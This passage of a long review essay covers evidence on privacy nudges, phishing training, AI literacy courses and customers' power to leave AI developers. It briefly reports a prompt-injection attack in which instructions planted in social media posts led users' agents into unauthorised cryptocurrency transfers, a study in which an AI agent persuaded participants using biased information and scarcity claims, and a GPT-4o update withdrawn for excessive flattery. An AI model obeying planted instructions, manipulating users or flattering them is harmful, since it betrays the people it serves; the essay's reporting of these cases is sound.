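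Nudges intended to make people disclose more had a larger effect (0.33 SD) than nudges intended to make them disclose less (0.20 SD), and the difference was statistically significant. A company that wants more data can use the same methods as a privacy campaigner, and the company usually chooses the default. The public can count on a protective default only where a law, a regulator or a large customer makes the company adopt it.

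### Security: what people know and what they click

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers spend heavily on training against it, and the training appears to work very well. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training and found an average effect of 0.75 standard deviations, more than seven times the average effect of financial education on behaviour.

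But most of those studies did not measure behaviour. One of the researchers explains in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs blog, that 48 measured factors that may lead to behaviour, such as knowledge, attitudes and intentions. Only 33 measured behaviour, and some of these relied on participants' own reports. The average effect was 1.02 SD on knowledge, attitudes and similar factors, but only 0.36 SD on behaviour (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80). Prümmer and colleagues describe this as a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour. That goes too far, because the interval includes both no effect and a large one.

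The studies behind these averages were often weak. In an earlier review of 142 papers, *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* (2023), the same researchers found that most evaluations were not experiments. The most common method was to test people before and after training. These tests often had few participants, many of whom were not employees.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measures clicks instead, using an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. About once a month, the centre sent each employee a fake phishing email. Employees who clicked on the link saw a training page if they were in four of the five groups, and only an error message if they were in the fifth. The training page gave either general advice or advice about that particular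 email, as text or as an interactive exercise.

On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjusting for differences between the emails, Ho and colleagues put the odds that a trained employee would click at 0.905 times the odds for an untrained one. An odds ratio (OR) can be converted roughly into an effect size:

d = ln(OR) × √3 / π

The result is a reduction of about 0.055 SD, roughly a fourteenth of the 0.75 SD in the meta-analysis.

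The subject of the fake email had a much larger effect on clicks than training did. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Training reduced clicks on a message about a login problem from 3.4 percent to about 1.1 percent, but it made almost no difference to the vacation email. Among untrained staff, 31.0 percent clicked on it, compared with between 29.9 and 32.0 percent in each trained group. By the end of the trial, 56 percent of employees had clicked on at least one fake email.

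One reason is that few employees studied the training material. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of all sessions. Employees who never clicked received no lesson, and about four in ten people in the trained groups never saw a training page. The trial is therefore a good test of training as employers deliver it, but not of how much people learn when they complete a lesson.

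Employees who completed an interactive exercise were later 19 percent less likely to click than others in the interactive groups who did not. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because employees who completed a text page had no such advantage. But employees had to answer every question to complete the exercise and only had to press a button at the bottom to complete a text page, so those who completed the exercise may already have been more conscientious.

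The medical centre also required an annual online security course. Employees who had taken it in the previous month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The course dates were not random, so this is weaker evidence than the trial, but they depended largely on when people had joined the organisation.

Other trials with untrained control groups have produced similar results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees at one company, in which trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later and smaller study by the same team, found that training could help a little. According to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing another test worked just as well. The lesson was no less effective when it was delayed until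 people had more time, which does not fit the theory that teaching works best at the moment of the mistake. Rewards did not help, and the researchers saw a risk that the training would make staff overconfident.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result. A company sent over 13,000 fake emails to its staff of more than 1,300 in a year and gave immediate feedback to those who clicked. Susceptibility fell by 52 percent within six to eight months. But the whole workforce took part, so there seems to have been no untrained group for comparison. One email can fool 15 times as many people as another, so less convincing emails later on could produce a similar fall.

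The content of the lesson may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a field experiment with 355 students and staff at a university. Some learned rules for spotting fraudulent emails, while others learned to pause and think about what they were being asked to do. Ten days later, 13.4 percent of the first group and 7.5 percent of the second responded to a fake request for their passwords. The idea deserves a larger trial, but the follow-up was short and the result depends on a few dozen people at most.

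### Booster sessions

Knowledge about security can fade within months. Ho and colleagues cite research in which quiz scores four or five months after training were no better than before it, and one study in which the improvement disappeared after a month. Research on misinformation suggests that a short refresher can help. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 11,000 participants on "inoculation", which warns people about misleading claims and explains how the deception works so that they can recognise it. The effects of texts and videos could last for a month, while those of a game seemed to fade sooner. When the effects faded, boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened them. The experiments tested how people judged what they read or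 saw, so they don't establish that boosters change what people share or believe in daily life. Boosters also have to reach the same people again. This is easy for a school or an employer, but the organisers of a public campaign may not know who saw the first lesson.

### When training works

| Field | Knowledge or confidence | Reported behaviour | Observed behaviour | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
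| Health | General health literacy up 0.48 SD after skills courses (Cochrane) | Better in most of the few studies that measured it | Much more cancer screening, with personal help | Mostly up to six weeks; six months at most in Walters and colleagues |
| Privacy | Slightly more confidence straight after training | More blocking of trackers; refusal of cookies faded | None in the Dutch experiment | Two weeks and two months |
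| Security | Knowledge, attitudes and intentions up 1.02 SD | Included in an uncertain average of 0.36 SD for all behaviour | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks | Eight months of tests |

In all three fields, teaching changes what people know or feel able to do more readily than what they do, and few researchers have followed participants for longer than six months. Still, the results for observed behaviour differ strikingly between cancer screening and phishing, and much of the difference comes from what each requires of people. A woman has a mammogram only occasionally and for her own benefit, and in the American trial a health worker helped her. An employee has to judge every email while doing other work, fraudsters can keep changing their approach, and much of the damage from a mistake falls on her employer.

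Training is therefore most likely to work when it shows people a specific action that benefits them directly and that they can take once or with help. They also have to pay attention to the training. Volunteers in one laboratory study of phishing spent 15 minutes on theirs, which may be why laboratory studies found larger effects than the hospital trial did.

Some lessons in AI literacy meet these conditions. If a chatbot has a setting that stops the developer from training on users' conversations, a teacher can show a class how to find it, and each pupil needs to change it only once. Checking all of a chatbot's answers is more like checking every email, and people will probably tire of it. Complaining about how a developer tested its model takes only one decision, but it mostly benefits other people, and few users would know where to send the complaint or what to ask for. A union or consumer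 group could help them by finding the right office and drafting the letter, much as the health workers helped the women in the screening trial.

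## What AI literacy courses teach and what they change

Users can't complain about a developer's decision unless they realise the developer made one. Whether AI literacy courses teach them this depends partly on the frameworks the courses are based on, which list what learners should know and help teachers plan lessons.

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge*, criticise four of these frameworks, published by the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO and, jointly, the European Commission and the OECD. They acknowledge that the frameworks differ in ambition. UNESCO wants students to be "co-creators", and Penn State addresses equity, labour and democracy. But they argue that all four train people to be careful consumers who use AI responsibly and check its output. They find that none substantively addresses the politics of training data, participation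 in governance, or the conditions in which companies build AI.

The US Department of Labor's framework fits this description. Kelly (2026), in *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy*, lists its five areas as understanding AI principles, exploring real-world uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. The department wrote the framework because it expects every worker to need these skills.

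The European framework is a harder case. Lund and Teel cite it through Milberg's *Why AI literacy is now a core competency in education* (2025), a World Economic Forum article about an early draft. The final version, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, appeared in June 2026 and contains 19 competences for schoolchildren, some of which concern companies. Advanced pupils should be able to analyse how companies may build AI systems "to serve particular interests". In one suggested activity, they look at screenshots of chatbots and discuss whether streak counts, character names or overly agreeable replies might be there to keep people using the product. This is almost the same as the lesson about flattery that began the chain from lesson to company. According to Rostan's *Your AILit Framework is Here*, pupils should also know that AI must be "understood, audited,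 and regulated".

Lund and Teel's criticism is therefore too strong about the interests behind AI, but right about taking part in governance. None of the 19 competences covers making a complaint, answering a public consultation or finding out which regulator is responsible for a product. The closest is a group of four called "Shape AI". Pupils read model cards, in which developers describe a model's training data, intended uses and limitations. They also set criteria for judging AI tools and redesign one that predicts demand for library books. They learn that people decide how AI systems work and practise making such decisions, but they don't practise influencing a company that has already decided something else.

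Lund and Teel would add lessons on how governments regulate AI and how people can take part, for example through public comments or labour organising. They point to the European Union's consultation on the AI Act, which drew over 400 responses, as a way for non-experts to participate. But the respondents they mention include civil society organisations and academic institutions, so the figure is weak evidence of participation by the general public. They also accept that someone still has to turn their proposal into lessons and test whether they work.

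A survey of 960 Americans suggests that this emphasis on checking outputs misses what people know least about. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave participants scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of faults in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin with the developer's decisions about design and release, such as how it collects and uses data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use AI competently and still not know about potentially harmful ways in which companies develop it.

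### Who writes the courses

Lund and Teel think the omission reflects the interests of the institutions that write AI literacy curricula, which they say are typically the same ones that create AI systems. This explanation doesn't fit their own examples, since a government department, a university and three international bodies don't sell AI models, but it fits some of the courses better.

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the British government's partnership with Google, Microsoft and IBM, which aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. A free website offers short courses developed by industry, and people who complete them earn a government-backed digital badge. Skills England, a government body, sets the benchmark for the content, so the companies do not fully control it. Still, a developer has good reason to teach people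 to use its products well and double-check the results, since disappointed customers may leave, but much less reason to teach them how to object to the release of a model. Comparing the courses would show whether developers act on these incentives.

Universities and governments offer AI lessons too, as do developers. The University of Helsinki and the company MinnaLearn offer a free course, Elements of AI, which over a million people have completed since 2018. In 2025, China's Ministry of Education told primary and secondary schools to teach AI, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils.

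Velasco and colleagues worry more about the quality of AI literacy training than about who pays for it. They found no published evidence that any programme, public or private, does what Article 4 of the AI Act calls for. Companies mostly train staff to be productive, and an employee can write good prompts (the instructions users type) without recognising when a model's output is misleading. Course providers can sell training that looks compliant without testing whether anyone learned from it. Velasco and colleagues therefore advise governments to develop a sound test of AI literacy before they introduce certificates for it.

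### What the trials found

Few researchers have tested AI literacy lessons against a comparison group and observed people's behaviour afterwards. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one of the simplest lessons, a short text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The researchers randomly assigned final-year high school students either to read the text or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

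Students adopted ChatGPT's wrong recommendations 52.1 percent of the time, which researchers call overreliance. The text did not significantly reduce overreliance, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

A longer, more practical lesson did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Then, in small groups, the pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

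Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, half of which left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5 percent of these incomplete prompts, and the others accepted 66.7 percent. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their average score was 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others, a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations.

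The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. So the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, such as ability in science. The pupils did not have to check facts against other sources or notice when a chatbot was flattering them, so the results don't show whether they could.

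Even so, the workshop's results differ from those of the short text, which left Puppart and Aru's students more doubtful of good advice. Clerc and colleagues saw a similar problem in pupils who had not taken the workshop, whose answers tended to get worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own. Workshop pupils could rewrite a prompt without getting worse answers. A lesson that makes people suspicious has limited value unless it also helps them tell good answers from bad ones. The same would apply to complaints about a developer, because a regulator can do more with a few accurate reports than with general distrust.

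Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested whether AI literacy helps people resist persuasion. They randomly assigned 274 American adults either to watch a video about the history of AI or to use LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes. LLMimic users play the part of a language model in training, predicting the next word in a text, copying example answers and choosing the reply that would earn the higher reward. The tutorial includes examples of stereotypes, manipulation and emotional appeals.

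Each participant then talked to an AI agent that tried to persuade them either to donate to a children's charity, to hand over money for no particular reason, or to choose a "featured" hotel. The agent's odds of success were 42 percent lower with people who had taken the LLMimic tutorial. If half of the people who watched the video gave in, about 37 percent of those who took the tutorial would. Converted in the same way as the phishing results, the effect is about 0.30 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to nearly 0.6. Participants also knew that the payments were imaginary, and they talked to the agent in the same session as the tutorial.

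The tutorial on how AI manipulates people reduced persuasion in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, so it may have made people more resistant in general rather than better at recognising manipulation. Fan and colleagues see signs of better judgement in the hotel task, where trained participants rated the agent as more truthful and socially responsible than the others did. Those ratings could equally count against the tutorial, because the agent was steering people towards particular hotels and, by the researchers' own count, often used biased information and claims of scarcity.

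### How long the lessons last

Clerc and colleagues tested pupils after two days, and Fan and colleagues tested adults within the hour. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, ran a larger trial in Chongqing, China, that included a delayed test. The trial randomly assigned 24 classes, with 480 vocational students, to four groups. One group learned a five-step procedure for making decisions, one had access to AI, one had both and one had neither. All four groups took the same career-planning course, with four weekly 45-minute training sessions in March 2026. Students who learned the procedure received fewer prompts each week, so that they would gradually learn to manage without them.

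The trial's test of reliance on AI was unusually demanding. Students received ten AI recommendations. Some were sound, while others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, did not fit the person's values or lacked enough information. To succeed on an item, a student had to respond appropriately to the advice, reach a suitable final judgement and give an adequate explanation. A student who rejected every recommendation would do badly on this test, but would do well on one that counts only how many wrong answers students accept.

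Xiong has finished the trial but has posted no results in the public registry. He registered the trial only after completing it, so readers cannot use the registry to confirm that he chose the main outcomes in advance. Dropout also differed between groups. Of the 120 students in each group, 114 who had AI and the decision procedure took the test of reliance, compared with 103 who had AI alone. Data collection ended less than six weeks after the last training session, so even the delayed test did not measure any effects in the following school year.

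Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, studied help from a chatbot rather than a course, following 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with the chatbot and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 percent on average while they were using it, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. The study is small, but it suggests that people do not become good at judging information just by talking to an AI system that is good at it.

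*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a better trial of AI literacy, in which researchers would randomly assign people to practical lessons, factual lessons or no lessons, and later observe how they used AI. The delay matters because the effects of similar lessons about misinformation weaken after about 13 days without a booster, according to research the paper cites. No trial of AI literacy has yet had a follow-up like those in financial education, some of which came years later.

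### Does more literacy mean more scrutiny?

One might expect people who know more about AI to trust it less and examine it more closely. Some research supports the first expectation. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found, in a comparison of countries and six further studies, that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. They were also more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. A course that explains how AI works might therefore make customers less eager to use it.

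But the people who knew less about AI also tended to think it less capable and less ethical. A course that reduced people's enthusiasm for AI might therefore also reduce their moral objections to it. A campaign against a developer would benefit from lower enthusiasm but would need those objections. As with financial quiz scores, these comparisons do not show that a course would change either attitude.

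Other research suggests that people who consider themselves AI-literate can be poor judges of their own work. Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from an American law school entrance test and let them use AI. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points, even though they could earn extra money for accurate estimates. People with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. A second study of 452 people found similar results. Most people sent ChatGPT only one prompt per problem and accepted the answer.

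In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to side with experts, talked to an AI system and then decided again. Between 38 and 44 percent, depending on the version of the AI system, switched from approving the experts' position to rejecting it. Participants with higher AI literacy were somewhat more likely to move away from the experts. This is a problem for the idea of literacy as a check, since the public will often need experts to tell them what is wrong with a model.

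These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Tully, Longoni and Appel tested what people knew about AI and looked at their willingness to use it. Welsch and colleagues had people rate their own AI literacy and looked at how accurately they judged their test scores. A self-rating partly measures confidence. Someone who overestimates her knowledge of AI may well overestimate her test score too, so some of the relationship between literacy and overconfidence may come from using self-ratings to measure literacy.

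### Self-rated and tested literacy

The difference between self-rated and actual skill also matters when judging courses. A confident pupil might rate her ability to spot AI errors at six out of seven, then accept ten recommendations, five of them wrong. A more cautious pupil who rates himself at three might catch four of the five errors. A survey of self-ratings would rank the first pupil higher, so a school that judged its course this way could improve its results just by making pupils more confident.

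This problem shows up in both trials, where questionnaires alone would have given researchers little information about what people did. The LLMimic tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy by about 0.58 standard deviations, but those ratings did not predict who gave in to persuasion, so they could not explain why the tutorial worked. In the French school, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI had almost no correlation with their scores on the science problems (r = .01). That questionnaire covered attitudes such as trust and perceived usefulness, and nobody had validated it for this age group, so it is only a rough guide to how literate the pupils thought they were.

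Tests of knowledge avoid some of the problem, but as with security training, better knowledge may not change behaviour. Clerc and colleagues observed behaviour by recording which prompts pupils accepted. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that few of the validated measures of AI literacy had been tested beyond basic validity, and none had been tested across cultures. PISA, the OECD's comparison of school pupils' skills, may provide better international data when it includes media and AI literacy in 2029.

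### Lessons that go out of date

AI literacy lessons can go out of date faster than financial education. Compound interest works the same way in 2026 as it did when the Brazilian pupils learned about it in 2010, but someone who learned to spot AI images by counting the fingers may now trust a fake because the hands look right.

Nama (2026) argues in *Agentic Literacy Debt* that AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, have made the existing lessons inadequate in a more basic way. Those lessons assume that users see an answer and have time to reconsider it before deciding what to do. An agent may send messages, delete records or transfer money before the user has seen anything. In one type of attack, criminals put instructions in public social media posts, and users' agents that processed the posts made unauthorised cryptocurrency transactions. Checking a chatbot's answers could not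 have prevented this, because the users had no answer to check.

Users of agents need to know what authority they are granting, how to monitor it and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Nama estimates that national curricula take five to seven years to update, while AI products change within months. He also points out that the products make learning difficult. A user often gives an agent access to her email or bank account by clicking a single "Allow" button, with no explanation of what the agent can do or how to withdraw permission.

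Nama presents an argument rather than new data, and he goes too far in claiming that no framework addresses the change. The final European framework, published in June 2026, has a section on dividing work between people and AI, in which advanced pupils set checkpoints, monitor progress and adjust roles. But its examples mostly concern writing, research and design, and none covers a pupil allowing an agent to spend money.

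Developers will keep choosing which data to train on and when to release a model, whatever the model can do. So lessons about who makes these decisions, and who can overrule them, would probably stay useful longer than lessons about typical errors, although laws and regulators change too. The frameworks leave out these lessons most often.

Knowing what AI can do now may not tell people what to expect from it next. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, polled its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults.

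The staff may be wrong. They know more about the company's research, but they chose to work there and may have a financial interest in its success. Either way, the difference in expectations affects which decisions people think need checking. Someone who expects AI to change slowly may worry about errors in today's chatbots, while someone who expects rapid progress may care more about the models a company is still training. Since the two groups already agree about the present, a course on what AI can do now would probably not bring their expectations closer.

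### Acts of oversight

Trials of AI literacy have measured whether people accept a wrong answer, revise a prompt or hand over imaginary money. No trial has measured whether a course leads people to complain to a developer or regulator, respond to a consultation, vote differently or take any other step to oversee a company. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes a better trial, but it too would observe only how people use AI.

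Researchers could measure some of these actions fairly easily. Six months after a course, they could send everyone in a trial the same link to a regulator's complaint form and count the complaints from each group. Experts who did not know which group each complaint came from could also judge whether it identified something the developer could change. Votes are harder to study because ballots are secret, so researchers would have to rely on turnout records or on what people told them. A fair trial would also need a course that covers these actions.

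## Informed customers and the power to leave

Customers can cancel a subscription in a minute, but complaining usefully about a developer takes knowledge that AI literacy courses seldom teach. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining or organising "voice". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes these as people's two basic responses when an organisation's performance gets worse.

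Customers can discipline a developer by leaving only if several conditions are met. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. They have to notice the flattery and realise that it results from something the developer decided. They need another chatbot that flatters less and is otherwise about as good. Enough of them have to leave for the loss to matter to the company, and the company has to find out why they left, or it may just cut the price.

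In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users reported that the new version's flattery was so excessive that it made the model unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. Users could spot the problem without taking a course because the flattery was crude and had appeared overnight. OpenAI could also learn from their complaints what to fix, which it could not have learned from unexplained cancellations.

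Four months later, users objected to a change that OpenAI said would reduce unhealthy reliance. The company had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and named a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of the improvements. Many users protested under #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts from the campaign, found that people's reasons included the value of long use and doubts about whether the replacement was adequate. Customers had changed the company's decisions twice in one year, and after first opposing flattery, they defended a model that, by OpenAI's own account, encouraged more unhealthy reliance than its successor.

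### What a small effect adds up to

Even if few people act on what a course teaches them, a large programme might still produce many departures. The following sum is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a country teaches 10 million people about AI developers, and 10 percent of them would have acted against a developer anyway, for example by changing chatbots. For something that people either do or don't do, the standard deviation depends only on the share p who do it:

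SD = √(p(1 − p)) = √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3

In trials of financial education, the average effect on behaviour was 0.10 SD. An effect of that size then raises the share who act by 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The table also gives results for the average effect after two years and for the much lower estimate from the early trials. Its last column compares the number of extra people who act with the 1.1 billion who used ChatGPT each month in spring 2026, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution*.

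| Effect | Rise in share who act | Extra people | Share of ChatGPT's monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 3.0 points | 300,000 | 0.027% |
| 0.057 SD | 1.7 points | about 170,000 | 0.016% |
| 0.018 SD | 0.5 points | about 54,000 | 0.005% |

Even the largest of these effects is small, at about one more pupil in a class of 30. But 300,000 people can matter where a minority is enough to change what a company offers. A hotel that serves everyone the same poor breakfast may improve it after losing a few fussy guests, which also benefits the guests who never minded. A developer that offers everyone the same model is in a similar position, as long as it can't give a better version to only the fussy customers.

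But 300,000 is a tiny minority of ChatGPT's users, and most chatbot users pay nothing. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) reports that Anthropic has the highest proportion of paying users of any AI assistant company, at 13 percent. If 13 percent of the 300,000 had been paying $20 a month, their departure would cost OpenAI about $9.4 million a year. OpenAI's one-year Pentagon contract, awarded in June 2025, was worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). To cost the company that much, about 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would have to stay away for a year.

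The estimate is probably too high as well. People gain less from leaving a chatbot on principle than from managing their own money better. The extra 300,000 would also be reacting to different companies, so some might leave OpenAI for Google while others did the reverse.

### Faults that customers cannot see

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al., 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which people can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods that buyers cannot judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part.

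Customers can see a chatbot's price before they subscribe and will discover within days whether it is slow or fawning. They may never discover how thoroughly the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, or what became of their old conversations. Competition therefore gives developers much less reason to improve these hidden qualities than the ones customers notice. An AI literacy course can teach customers that safety testing matters, but they still can't tell from talking to the chatbot whether the developer did any. They have to rely on what the developer publishes or on somebody else's inspection, such as a scorecard that compares developers.

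Even specialists can miss what a seller doesn't disclose. Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor's customers are programmers, who surely know more about AI than most people will learn from any course. It is encouraging that one skilled outsider was enough to inform all of them, but the outsider had a product to examine, and a safety test that a developer skipped may leave no trace in the product.

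### People with nothing to cancel

Only customers can leave an AI developer, but AI also affects many other people. In a joint report published in November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China point out that most Americans encounter AI every day without knowing it, for example when a pharmacy texts them about a prescription or a bank asks about an unusual purchase. A patient who distrusts the model behind her pharmacy's messages can't close an account with its developer, because she doesn't have one. To avoid the model by changing pharmacies, she would need to know which model each pharmacy used.

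Even that might not cost the developer anything. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. Qwen is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. According to IANS, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Alibaba would therefore lose no fees if every guest left Airbnb in protest.

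People can also be harmed by an AI model that somebody else uses against them. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from the developer DeepSeek. Boycotting DeepSeek would not have made the banks' customers any safer, because the attacker was the one using the model and was presumably satisfied with it.

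### The cost of switching

Customers who want to leave are often held back by what they have built up with the old service. Wu cites research on data portability, the ability to take one's data to a competitor. Without it, users who have put a lot of data into a platform find it harder to leave and have less bargaining power when prices or services change. A long-term ChatGPT user may have years of conversations there, along with saved details about her job, her children's names and how she likes her emails written.

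Still, chatbots are easier to leave than many products. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* says trying an alternative costs almost nothing, and EMARKETER notes that consumers are already switching between assistants. Competitors have a reason to make switching even easier. When ChatGPT ran into trouble over a military contract in early March 2026, Anthropic launched a tool that lets people import their chatbot's memory from another company's product, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* (2026). But even if switching is generally easy, that doesn't help someone who values one particular model. The people who protested about GPT-4o had plenty of other chatbots available but did not regard them as replacements.

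Businesses and public institutions spend far more per contract than individuals do. *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, describes one person who gathered 500 signatures urging the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. About 4,200 individual subscribers paying $20 a month spend a million dollars a year between them. A few hundred people inside one institution may therefore affect a developer's income more than several thousand individual customers, if they can persuade the institution to cancel.

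### What expert buyers choose on

If knowledge of AI made buyers care about how developers behave, the effect should be clearest at companies whose engineers test models for a living. The House committees spent seven months investigating why three such companies, Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, had adopted Chinese models. They obtained company documents, internal evaluations and briefings.

They concluded that cost, ease of customisation and performance close to that of the best models were driving adoption. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", as quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 model families that each cost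 at least $5,000 to run.

The committees see a precedent in telecommunications. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE was a direct threat to American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, expects companies to repeat the mistake and "ignore security and safety issues" to reduce their initial costs (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

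The report is not neutral evidence. It calls on Washington to promote American open-weight models, and its sample was picked from companies already using Chinese ones, so its findings can't show how many buyers considered the same models and rejected them. Montgomery's remark is also unfair to Airbnb, which runs its models on US servers. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

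More plausibly, these companies dealt with the risks to themselves and paid less attention to the risks to the country. DoorDash's expertise made it good at finding models that suited its own needs. It also kept the company able to switch models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model inside a larger system but could drop most of the others almost at once. A company that can leave so easily could put real pressure on a developer if it ever had a commercial reason to care about the developer's conduct.

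### The boycott of ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign of 2026 is a good test of customers' power to leave, because it was large and app data recorded what users did. It began with political complaints. According to GameRevolution's *Here's Why 'QuitGPT' Campaign is Trending*, the campaign alleged that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a substantial sum to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, and objected that the US immigration agency ICE used a résumé-screening tool powered by an OpenAI model. On its website, QuitGPT, the campaign also complained about advertising, emotional dependence, data centres and OpenAI's abandonment of its original non-profit mission.

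The boycott grew rapidly at the end of February. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and on 27 February the Pentagon announced that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon at almost the same time, and critics feared it would allow mass surveillance of Americans.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February. Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged three times their level in the previous month. One-star reviews rose 775 percent in a day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

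The effect on use was smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and by another 5 percent on the Sunday. Some of this may have been the usual weekend lull, since they were down only 2 percent compared with the previous week. American visits to the website fell by 17 percent compared with the previous week. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose by 3 percent on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

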